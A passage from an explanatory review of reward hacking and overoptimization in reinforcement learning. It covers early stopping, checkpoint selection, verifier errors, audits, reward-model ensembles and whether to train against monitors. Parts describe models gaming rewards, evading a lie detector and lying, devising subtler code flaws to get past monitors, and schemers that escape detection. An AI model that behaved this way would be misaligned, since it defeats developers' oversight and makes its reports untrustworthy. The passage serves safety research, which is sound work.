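A whole run contains many overlapping windows, which makes a false alarm much more likely. Six readings have 720 possible orders, and 349 of them contain no two declines in a row, according to a table in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, OEIS's *Number of permutations of n elements not containing the consecutive pattern 123*. A flat run with six readings thus has a 52% chance of setting off the rule. The same kind of count gives the other entries here:

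| Declines required (k) | Chance per window | Chance over 6 readings | Chance over 20 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 52% | 97% |
| 3 | 1/24 | 11% | 47% |
| 4 | 1/120 | 1.5% | 11% |

A job gets about six readings when they come after every 15% of training, and about twenty at every 5%. Zhang and colleagues recommend considering more frequent readings because these save computing, but report no false-positive rate for that schedule.

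Stopping a flat run does little harm if the run would have stayed flat, because the platform keeps the best checkpoint, but it loses any further gains that would have come after the plateau. A developer may also take the alarm as evidence of reward hacking when nothing is wrong with the reward.

A larger k (more patience) reduces false alarms but delays real ones, and slow declines are hard to detect in any case. If a score falls by 0.01 per reading with noise of 0.02, two declines in a row appear in 34% of windows, only twice as often as for a flat score. Scoring four times as many prompts halves the noise and raises the 34% to 54%, but it doesn't reduce false alarms on a flat score. To reduce those too, a developer can ignore declines that are small compared with the noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest thresholds of this kind as future work.

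### Why the best checkpoint looks too good

Once a run has stopped, the developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest held-out score, and that score is biased upward. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores carry independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true one. At an accuracy near 50%, a test with 1,000 questions has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the chosen checkpoint would look about three points better than it is. Using the same questions every time reduces the bias somewhat, because an unusually easy set of questions raises every checkpoint's score without changing their order.

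The effect is large in real training runs. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 finished runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They split the test questions in half at random, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. Averaged over 200 splits per run, the chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the last one on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half. The 95% interval for the 0.05-point gain runs from −0.22 to 0.34, so the true gain may be zero.

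These models were trained on example answers rather than a reward, and their last checkpoints were nearly as good as any. There is much more to gain from choosing a checkpoint when a reinforcement learning run declines, as in the science run that ended 21.5 points below its peak. The chosen checkpoint's score is still biased in that case.

In 60 runs on mathematics, Chang and colleagues found that using about 310 questions instead of 32 to choose a checkpoint raised accuracy on new questions by 0.32 points. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave a model 0.70 points worse than keeping the last one.

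A final test on untouched questions removes this bias, but not the systematic errors of the judge that grades it.

### Whether training data alone could raise the alarm

All of these checks cost money, but training already produces logs for free. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing checkpoints from those logs alone, by adding up the rewards for the samples on which the model was most uncertain. In its experiments, this consistently matched or beat choosing with validation data. But the logged rewards come from the scorer used in training, so the method gives no direct evidence about that scorer's mistakes.

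Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a limit on what any such method can guarantee. In their version of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, and both earn the same reward. Suppose the share of answers it accepts rises from 60% to 70%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 45%. The reward then rises, even though correct answers fall from 42% to 38.5% of the total.

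Two versions of a programming task with the same tests show why the training record can't reveal this. In one version, every program that passes is correct, while in the other, some passing programs fail on inputs that the tests omit. If training starts from the same model and uses the same random choices in both, the model writes the same first program, the tests return the same result, and the update is the same. Each later step then matches too. The two records are identical, including all probabilities and gradients, so an alarm calculated from the record goes off in both versions or in neither, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

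Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't identify which ones. For any task with both right and wrong accepted answers, there is a second task with the same verifier in which the two are swapped. The training record is again the same, so any guess about whether a particular answer is right will be wrong in one of the two tasks. An adjustment to training that makes wrong answers rarer in the first task makes correct answers rarer in the second. This is also true of KL penalties, which limit how much the probability of accepted errors can change but not whether it goes up or down.

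These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible task with a given verifier. They don't show that an alarm will fail on a particular task, because people usually know something about what a correct answer looks like. For example, a reviewer uses such knowledge to notice that a program only prints the expected outputs for the test inputs. The self-internalization gap could therefore still track a panel's scores in four runs. The angle-based stopping criterion does have a guarantee, but it depends on a bound that someone has to supply beforehand.

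### What audits add

The missing information can come from *audits*, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are really correct. Moya and colleagues use them to change the training update:

update direction = g − λh⊥

Here g is the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and h is the direction that raises the probability of audited errors fastest. The part of h perpendicular to g is h⊥, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting h⊥ doesn't slow the rise in acceptance at that moment, because it is perpendicular to g. If accepted errors become less likely while acceptance keeps rising, correct answers must become more likely.

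The proof requires accurate audits that cover every error the policy produces and the verifier accepts, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the push towards errors. It also requires the verifier to accept all correct answers. Auditing only some of the errors can work if reducing those also reduces the rest.

The researchers tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint whose last pair was right and whose other digits included at least one mistake, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last pair. They then ran 20 short rounds of GRPO with five random seeds:

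| Training | Accepted | Correct | Average audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | – |
| Verifier reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0 |
| All accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| About a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

Subtracting all of h instead of only h⊥ worked about as well in the end, with 98.4% correct under full audits, but it was slower. After five rounds, it had reached 65.6% on a separate set of prompts, compared with 85.0% for subtracting only h⊥.

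This setting is favourable for audits because the task has one obvious shortcut, the model had practised it beforehand, and a program supplied perfect labels. Audits of long medical answers would be slower and less reliable.

The correction also trains on the audit results, so those labels are no longer a held-out check. A developer who only wanted an alarm could have kept the labels out of training and needed far fewer of them. Before reinforcement learning began, 56% of the accepted answers were wrong, so an audit of 30 of them would have found about 17 errors.

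## Ensemble disagreement as a penalty and as a warning

A developer can compare several reward models without new labels, whereas an audit needs a person or program that can tell whether an answer is correct. The developer trains the models, together called an *ensemble*, on the same task and measures how far apart their scores are. If the models make different mistakes, an output that exploits one model's mistake gets a high score from that model and lower scores from the others. The developer can subtract this disagreement from the reward, so that the policy avoids outputs on which the models differ, or leave it out of the reward and watch it for signs that training has gone too far.

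### Agreement on familiar outputs

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models disagree. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. On new human comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 models at the largest size picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

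Models with similar accuracy can still have learned different things. Suppose the better summaries in the training data are usually longer and more specific. A model that rewards length and a model that rewards specificity will rank those summaries alike but disagree about a long, vague one. The data aren't enough to determine which model is right, a situation researchers call *underspecification*.

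Optimization produces outputs of this unfamiliar kind. When one of the largest reward models selected the best of 64 summaries, the gain over a random summary was 2.21 by its own scores, 1.96 by the scores of models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 by those of models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore depended on which model selected the summary. Two models with different pretraining chose the same summary 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models with the same pretraining.

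### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward:

Mean: R = average of the scores

Minimum: R = lowest score

Variance penalty: R = average of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Here is an invented example with three reward models and λ = 1:

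| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.007 | 1.99 |
| B | 3.0, 1.0, 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.747 | 1.45 |
| C | 3.1, 3.0, 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.007 | 3.09 |

The mean ranks B above A because B's two high scores outweigh its low one. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank A above B, although the variance penalty would reverse that order if λ were below about 0.27. C wins under every rule, which is the right result if C is an excellent answer. If C exploits a flaw common to all three models, none of the rules will reject it, and the models disagree about C as little as they do about A.

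The scores also need a common zero point. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which determine only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If one model scores a pair of answers 1 and 2 and another scores them 6 and 7, the models agree completely about the pair, yet the variance for each answer is 6.25. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small term to reward model training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

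### What the penalty achieved

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-reward design with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and the gold scores, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Most ensembles had five proxies with 44 million parameters each, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers used both clean labels and labels with 25% flipped at random to imitate disagreement between human raters.

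The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats. The final gold reward was about 30% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, gold reward eventually fell when the ensemble's scores were averaged, but not under the other two rules for combining them. The difference was less striking on individual prompts. With noisy labels, the ensemble's chosen answer beat the single model's about 58% of the time, whichever rule the ensemble used.

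With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty each reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a KL weight of 0.2, and the policy gained much less.

Their usual runs lasted 3,000 steps. They extended some runs with noisy labels to 10,000 steps, found that gold reward stayed close to its best level, and concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The long runs included the KL penalty of 0.01, and Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty makes a policy settle at a limited distance from its starting point, so the extra steps may not have moved the policy much further. The researchers also needed a gold model to know that quality had held up. A developer without one would still need a held-out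 check to know whether the ensemble had worked.

The label noise also suited the method, because random flips don't favour any particular kind of answer. Human raters, however, often make errors in the same direction, and every member of the ensemble can learn those errors.

The sample answers from these experiments suggest another weakness that the reward models share. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. Using the minimum or the variance penalty gave more readable answers, but the four answers put the airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away, so at least three were wrong. A reward model with 44 million parameters is unlikely to have learned the distance, and adding four similar models doesn't fix that.

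### Which differences between members help

The five members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of this kind with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. They trained both kinds on human preferences and scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences.

When a single reward model of the largest size chose the best of 64 summaries, the evaluator preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of an ensemble of models that size raised this to 87.3% when the members had different fine-tuning seeds and to 90.0% when they had different pretraining seeds. The rule for combining scores mattered less, as four rules gave results between 88.3% and 90.0% with different pretraining seeds, and the plain mean did best.

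Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further. The table gives the evaluator's scores for summaries under two KL penalties, with ensembles that averaged their members' scores. The weaker penalty lets the policy earn more training reward, so a lower evaluator score under that penalty is a sign of overoptimization.

| Parameters per member | Reward | KL penalty 0.03 | KL penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
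| 220 million | Single model | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million | Different fine-tuning seeds | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million | Different pretraining seeds | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | Single model | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million | Different fine-tuning seeds | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million | Different pretraining seeds | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | Single model | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3 billion | Different fine-tuning seeds | 2.09 | 2.36 |
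| 3 billion | Different pretraining seeds | 2.00 | 2.37 |

With the smallest members, no ensemble prevented the decline. With 770 million parameters per member, only ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds prevented it. With 3 billion, there was no decline even without an ensemble, at least according to this evaluator.

The researchers then tested the policies trained with the largest reward models using a second evaluator, a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not learned from the preference data. It showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as KL divergence grew. The first evaluator probably shared some of the ensembles' errors because it had learned from the same comparisons, so a developer who used it as a held-out check would have missed part of the problem.

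Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that put several output layers on one shared network, add small sets of trainable parameters to it, or average the parameters of several reward models. These methods vary only the fine-tuning, whereas varying the pretraining helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. A model with averaged parameters also gives only one score per output, so there is no disagreement to penalize or monitor.

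### Errors that every member makes

Even different pretraining did not prevent every kind of reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the outputs of policies trained on ensembles of this kind and found several habits that had grown during training:

| Task | Change under the ensemble | Human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Lists rose to about half of answers | Lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
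| Summaries of Reddit posts | Length doubled, and so did the longest stretch of copied text | Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying |
| Factually consistent news summaries | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers | Not applicable, because the reward came from a model that checks consistency |

For Reddit summaries, training greatly exaggerated a weak preference in the data. For news summaries, the policy learned to avoid mistakes simply by writing short summaries without numbers, which contain less that could be wrong.

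The lists are harder to explain, because raters had shown no preference for them. Yet three of the five reward models, when used alone, also led to policies that wrote lists about half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for outputs near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but underestimate it far from the data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, as with output C in the invented example.

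### The limits of comparing scores

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out mathematically what disagreement can detect. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality plus an error c + u, where c is the same for all judges and u is specific to each judge. If all these parts are independent, a panel of J judges has:

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

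average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The common error c appears only in the first equation. Averaging does not reduce it, and disagreement does not register it. The table applies the equations to four judges whose individual errors have a variance of 1:

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the average | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
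| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.1 |

The panel with the least reliable average also has the least disagreement. The last column comes from the formula J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ], where J is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. As J grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 the average of even a thousand judges is less reliable than the average of two independent ones.

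A more sophisticated statistic would not solve the problem. Output C's scores of 3.1, 3.0 and 3.2 could mean that its true quality is 3.1 and the errors are 0, −0.1 and 0.1, or that its true quality is 0.6 and the errors are 2.5, 2.4 and 2.6. As with Moya and colleagues' identical training records, no calculation from these scores alone can tell the two cases apart. Afrin and Shihab prove that identifying an error common to the judges requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

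In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a more optimistic result for a policy that optimally balances the average of n reward models against a KL penalty. As n grows, the policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy trained on the gold reward itself. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many reward models would roughly halve it. But the proof assumes that the models' errors average to zero on every output, which rules out an error they all share. The researchers acknowledge this and leave systematic bias to future work.

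Afrin and Shihab estimated that, because of shared errors, four reward models from three model families were worth about 1.5 independent judges when scoring answers from two small language models. The estimate may be too low because they measured errors against a single held-out reward model, and they prove that random noise in such a reference looks like an error common to all the judges. In a simulation where the true error variance of the average score was 0.625, using one noisy reference raised the estimated variance to as much as 1.626, while using two references with independent errors gave 0.623.

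Their other test avoided this difficulty by using mathematics problems with known answers. A language model with 360 million parameters made 32 attempts at each of 120 problems, and five reward models chose among the attempts. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct attempt.

| Rule for choosing an attempt | Problems with a correct attempt chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
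| Mean of five | 10.0% |
| Minimum of five | 10.8% |
| Disagreement penalty | 10.8% |

Averaging all five models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 points over the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The mean and the more cautious rules differed by a single problem. Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules beat the mean only with noisy labels and far more samples, so 32 attempts may be too few to show a benefit from caution.

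### Watching disagreement without penalizing it

Low disagreement between ensemble members means something different when training penalizes disagreement. In PPO runs with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that the variance between members rose to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy trained on the ensemble mean. It rose by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty with λ = 0.1.

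A policy can keep the variance low and avoid the penalty by writing outputs that all the ensemble members score correctly, or that they all overrate by the same amount. Once disagreement is part of the reward, training lowers it directly, so low disagreement is much weaker evidence that the policy is still improving.

When the reward is the ensemble mean, training doesn't directly reduce disagreement, so a rise in it is more informative. But every member still contributes to the reward, and the policy still benefits from errors they share. A cleaner design would train on one reward model and use the others only for monitoring. In a similar setup, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps during reinforcement learning and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward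 models had different pretraining.

Neither group used these readings to stop a run, so their experiments don't show how often a rule based on disagreement alone would miss a decline or stop a healthy run.

Choosing a threshold for such a rule could be difficult. In Coste and colleagues' runs that optimized the ensemble mean, variance started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones but rose by a similar factor (2.5 and almost 3). An absolute threshold chosen for one ensemble might therefore never be reached in another, or might be exceeded from the start. Disagreement can also rise because the policy has found a better kind of answer that is missing from the training data.

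Afrin and Shihab describe an earlier study, by Gleave and Irving in 2022, in which the uncertainty estimated from an ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to the reward models' errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model.

### A warning from one model's internal representation

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a single reward model to look for unfamiliar outputs. The model compresses each answer into a vector, called its latent representation, and calculates a score from that vector. Its training objective favours keeping information that predicts human preferences and penalizes keeping other information about the answer. Most of the trained policies' answers that GPT-4 classified as overoptimized lay far from the starting model's answers in the latent space.

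The researchers turned this observation into the *Cluster Separation Index*. They group the trained policy's answers into clusters in the latent space. For each cluster, they find the distance d from its centre to the nearest answer from the starting model. The index is then:

CSI = sum over clusters of (number of answers in the cluster × d)

A small group of very unusual answers can dominate the index. If 90 answers form a cluster at a distance of 0.2 and ten form another at a distance of 6, the index is 18 + 60 = 78. It would be 20 if all 100 answers were at a distance of 0.2.

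In a training run on helpfulness prompts with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. InfoRM had no part in that run's reward, so the index was a held-out check. When InfoRM supplied the reward, the index stayed low, but this is weaker evidence because the same model produced both the reward and the index. GPT-4's comparisons on helpfulness prompts provide separate support, favoring the policy trained with InfoRM in 54.5% of cases and the policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 12.0%.

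Miao and colleagues propose the index as a signal for early stopping. It has the same basic weakness as distance from a trusted policy, since answers can be unusual because they are better. GPT-4's instructions also listed known kinds of failure, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the match between outliers and overoptimized answers is weak evidence about failures that weren't on the list.

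The index depends on InfoRM's compressed representation. In ordinary reward models, the researchers found that outliers were only weakly related to overoptimization. They also acknowledge that the index responds with some delay and requires generating answers to test prompts. Because the index jumped once and then stayed high, a stopping rule would need to compare it with a threshold instead of waiting for several rises in a row.

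## Selecting with a test versus training on it

In the ensemble experiments, low disagreement became weaker evidence once the reward penalized disagreement. In March 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that training models on a test has a very different effect from using the test to reject finished models. Rejection also favours models that score well on the test, so one might expect it to weaken the test as evidence too. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay about which measures of good behaviour to use in training, discusses MacDermott's argument. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer.

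### One good idea in ten

Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intend. Only one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because a small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails would make it pass without making it aligned.

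The developer could save the test for the end of training, throw away any model that fails, and start again with another random idea. On average, a thousand training runs would give these results:

| | Models | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 900 | 90 | 810 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned, compared with 10% of all models. Since 180 in 1,000 pass, the developer needs about 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes.

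If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, MacDermott expects only about 10% of the resulting models to be aligned, because training would turn misaligned models that fail into similar misaligned models that pass. He acknowledges that the 10%, unlike the 50%, is a judgement about how training behaves and not a result of the arithmetic.

He compares the two methods to two ways of finding a French speaker to give a million pounds to. If you stop people in the street and ask them to translate a sentence, the first person who can do it probably speaks French. If you first put up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, the first person to claim the money may have looked up the translation.

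The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Before the test, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9. Aligned models pass nine times as often as misaligned ones (0.9 versus 0.1), so the odds after a pass are even. A second test with the same accuracy and independent errors multiplies the odds by nine again, so 90% of the models that pass both tests are aligned. Since 9% of models pass both, getting one that does takes about 11 runs on average.

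The gain is smaller if the tests make the same mistakes. For example, if half of the misaligned models that pass one test also pass the other, only 64% of the models that pass both would be aligned. Ensembles likewise add little when their members make the same errors.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If one idea in a hundred works and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability of alignment from 1% to 2%. MacDermott concedes that the outlook would then be bleak, but notes that several decent, independent tests could together be as good as one excellent test. However, this could require too many runs. If aligned models pass each test 80% of the time and misaligned ones 40%, passing seven independent tests would raise the probability to 56%, but the developer would need about 270 runs to find a model that passes them all.

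### What a pass is worth after training on the test

Training on a test can remove the difference in pass rates that made a pass informative. The table continues the example and assumes that training makes no additional model aligned:

| Use of the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned share of passing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Trained on, hiding half of the detectable failures | 90% | 55% | 15% |
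| Trained on, hiding all of them | 100% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, a pass is no evidence of alignment. Every model would also pass if training had made them all aligned, so the developer can't tell from the pass rate whether training removed all the misalignment or hid whatever remained. Finding out requires another check that training hasn't compromised.

A test can even become misleading. Suppose a developer trains models to confess few mistakes. A mostly aligned model that honestly reports its small errors might then fail the test more often than a misaligned model that never admits any. Rejecting the models that fail would lower the share of aligned models among those that remain, so the developer would do better to keep the first model it trained.

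*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some measures for training and others for evaluation, but a measure can lose value even if nobody trains on that exact version of it. The essay quotes Neel Nanda, who researches how models work internally, on *probes*, small classifiers that detect a property such as deception from a model's internal activations. If a developer trains against one fixed probe, Nanda expects that a new probe fitted afterwards would probably still work. If the developer refits the probe every 100 steps and keeps training against it, he worries that the model's internal representations will become hard for probes to read.

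### Why selection is weaker pressure

A developer who uses a test to select a model can only choose among models that training has already produced. If there are n models, the probability that the chosen one has a particular property is at most the sum of each model's probability of having it. Suppose one training run in a million produces a model that recognizes the test and fakes its answers. Choosing the best of 20 runs raises the chance of getting such a model to at most 20 in a million, no matter how well it scores on the test.

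The best-of-n formula for KL divergence supports the same conclusion. Applied to whole models instead of outputs, it gives an upper limit of about 2.0 nats on the divergence from choosing the best of 20 independent runs. Retrying until a model passes MacDermott's test moves the distribution by −ln 0.18, or 1.7 nats. These distances are between distributions over possible models, so they are not comparable with the earlier distances between two policies' outputs.

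Gradient training has no such limit. Each update changes the weights to raise the score, and the next update builds on the result, so a way of hiding bad behaviour that is rare at first can become common over thousands of updates. But training can only reinforce what the policy does, so it may never find a trick that requires 300 exact actions in a row. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, which rules out this protection.

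But even if failing and passing models are close together, training won't necessarily turn one into the other. One critic of the argument pointed out that the rest of the training objective matters too. If misaligned models that fail the test have 10 units less loss on the rest of the objective, an extra incentive of 1 unit for passing may change little. If both kinds of model have the same loss, that incentive could be enough to turn failing models into passing ones. MacDermott's 10% is therefore a plausible result for an easily circumvented test, but it doesn't hold for every test.

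Checkpoints from one run are a poor substitute for independent runs, because each one starts from the weights of the last. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of being aligned throughout and is otherwise misaligned throughout. If the test's errors are independent between checkpoints, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 checkpoints from a misaligned run passes. A developer who keeps any checkpoint that passes would get an aligned model only 11% of the time. Choosing an earlier checkpoint helps when the model's behaviour got worse during the run, as in the medical run, but not when every checkpoint is misaligned.

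It also matters whether the developer selects training examples or whole models. Some developers discard examples that a detector flags for reward hacking, without adding a penalty. If the remaining examples update the weights, the detector has still influenced training, and repeating this at every step favours hacks that the detector misses. The protection in MacDermott's argument comes from rejecting whole models and starting again.

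### Stopping on a second reward model

An earlier forum discussion raised the same question about early stopping. One participant argued that stopping when a second reward is high amounts to selecting for the sum of the two rewards. Another replied that the processes differ because no gradients flow from the second reward to the policy. For example, choosing among 12 runs with different random seeds can pass on at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information from the second reward.

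A commenter who writes as aog proposed an experiment based on Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design, with a limited number of labelled comparisons. The researcher would train two reward models on different samples of the comparisons, use one to train the policy, and use the other to decide when to stop training. The researcher would then use the gold model to measure how well this worked compared with other uses of the same data. In a variant, the stopping model would learn from altered or especially difficult examples, which might make its errors less similar to those of the training reward.

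Nobody appears to have published the full comparison. Anthropic's 2022 experiment with a split preference dataset comes close, but it didn't test whether stopping when gains no longer carried over gave a better policy than training one reward model on all the data. Holding back half of the comparisons provides a stopping signal but leaves less data for the training reward, so it isn't obvious which approach is better.

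### Ideas that fail together

MacDermott's calculation assumes each retry independently has a 10% chance of success. A commenter objected that training ideas are likely to succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy enough that many work or hard enough that almost none do. The people who propose the ideas also read each other's work and share assumptions, and two runs may differ only in a few settings.

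In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who retries until a model passes will eventually find one in both cases, so the final model has a 10% chance of being aligned, no better than if the developer had trained on the test.

The number of failures also matters in this case. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But if five models fail before one passes, the chance falls to about 1 in 59,000, because each failure is evidence that nothing on the list works.

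Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that a fifth of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do, so the average is still one in ten. Retrying until a model passes then gives an aligned model 35% of the time, which is between these results. MacDermott agreed that his argument matters only when some ideas work and others don't, but he doubted that every idea would work even if alignment turned out to be easy.

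The developer may also be unable to afford retries. With a budget of three independent runs, there is a 55% chance that no model passes MacDermott's test. The developer would then have to give up or release a model that had failed. The critic who raised the point about the training objective imagined runs costing $10 billion each, and suggested using the best tests on cheaper, disposable runs to learn which ideas are bad. This could save money, but it works only if results from cheaper models hold for the final one, and in the traffic simulator they did not.

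### How repeated selection turns into training

Developers rarely choose the next idea at random. They look at which models scored well, change the method accordingly, and try again. MacDermott acknowledges that this searches more effectively than his random retries and can overfit to the test, but he argues that in practice this is much less of a problem than training on the test directly.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, who compares repeated adjustment to multiple comparisons in statistics. If ten misaligned models each have a 10% chance of passing a test, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. A Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts, so to keep the overall chance below 10%, the developer would need a test that each misaligned model has only a 1% chance of passing.

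This correction handles lucky passes, but it doesn't help when every misaligned model has learned to pass the test. Millidge also suggests reserving some data or interpretability tools that nobody trains against, and aborting the whole process if any of them reveals a problem. The developer would have to treat an abort as a serious event, because if each one leads to a small adjustment and another attempt, the reserved tools become part of the search too.

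How much value a test loses depends on what developers learn from each failure. The word "fail" alone gives them at most one bit of information, while a transcript of the failure gives them much more and may help them either fix the cause or produce a model that no longer fails in that visible way.

### When training on the test could be better

The case for holding a test out assumes that the share of aligned models stays the same. The critic argued that this is the wrong thing to take for granted, because training on a test can change how many models are aligned as well as how informative a pass is. The odds of alignment among passing models are the product of both:

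(odds of alignment before testing) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

In MacDermott's example, selecting with a held-out test multiplies the odds of alignment by nine, raising the probability from 10% to 50%. If training on the test makes a pass uninformative, training gives a better result only if it raises the share of aligned models above 50%. A smaller improvement could still be attractive to a developer with a limited budget. For example, if training on the test raised the share to 40%, the developer would get a 40% chance of alignment from one run, instead of a 50% chance after an average of 5.6 runs.

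Training on an alignment test would most plausibly produce more aligned models if values form early in training and then persist. Asking a model whether it is aligned is a poor test of a capable model, which could lie. A weaker model may be less able to lie, so rewarding the right answer at that stage might shape its values before it learns to fake them. The question would be nearly useless as a final test, but more of the final models might be aligned. This argument depends on values persisting in this way, which nobody has shown.

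Existing training objectives already include some measures of alignment. Nanda argues that all training optimizes some proxy for desired behaviour, so developers have to decide which proxies to use. Human ratings, for instance, reward some honest and helpful behaviour, so a final test based on similar ratings would have lost some of its value before the developer decided whether to train on it. Bronson Schoen replied that a held-out detector matters most. If a developer trains against a model's internal activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, the activations may just have stopped revealing it.

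*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* nevertheless favours using some, and perhaps many, proxies in training, provided they are strong and differ from one another. It cites an experiment by the research organization FAR in which a lie detector helped label training data. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, and training strongly penalized moving away from an honest starting model, the models lied less than 25% of the time.

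The essay also describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to insert hidden flaws into code. When only one monitor influenced the reward, the model used its reasoning to get past it by devising subtler flaws or persuading it that the code was harmless. When one monitor read the code and another also read the reasoning, the model could not use reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the second monitor.

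These details are second-hand, and a language model supplied some of them for the essay, so the exact figures may be wrong. The researchers also knew which behaviour was bad in both experiments. A developer who trains against a detector in an unfamiliar setting would not know this, and would need another check to tell whether the model is honest or is evading the detector.

### Three kinds of model and one ratio

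A researcher writing about monitors for *scheming*, in which a model hides its real goals from its developers, made the disagreement more precise by dividing the models that training might produce into aligned models (with probability A), schemers that the monitor catches (W), and schemers that it misses (S). In an invented example, A is 30%, W is 60% and S is 10%, so training is three times as likely to produce an aligned model as an undetected schemer.

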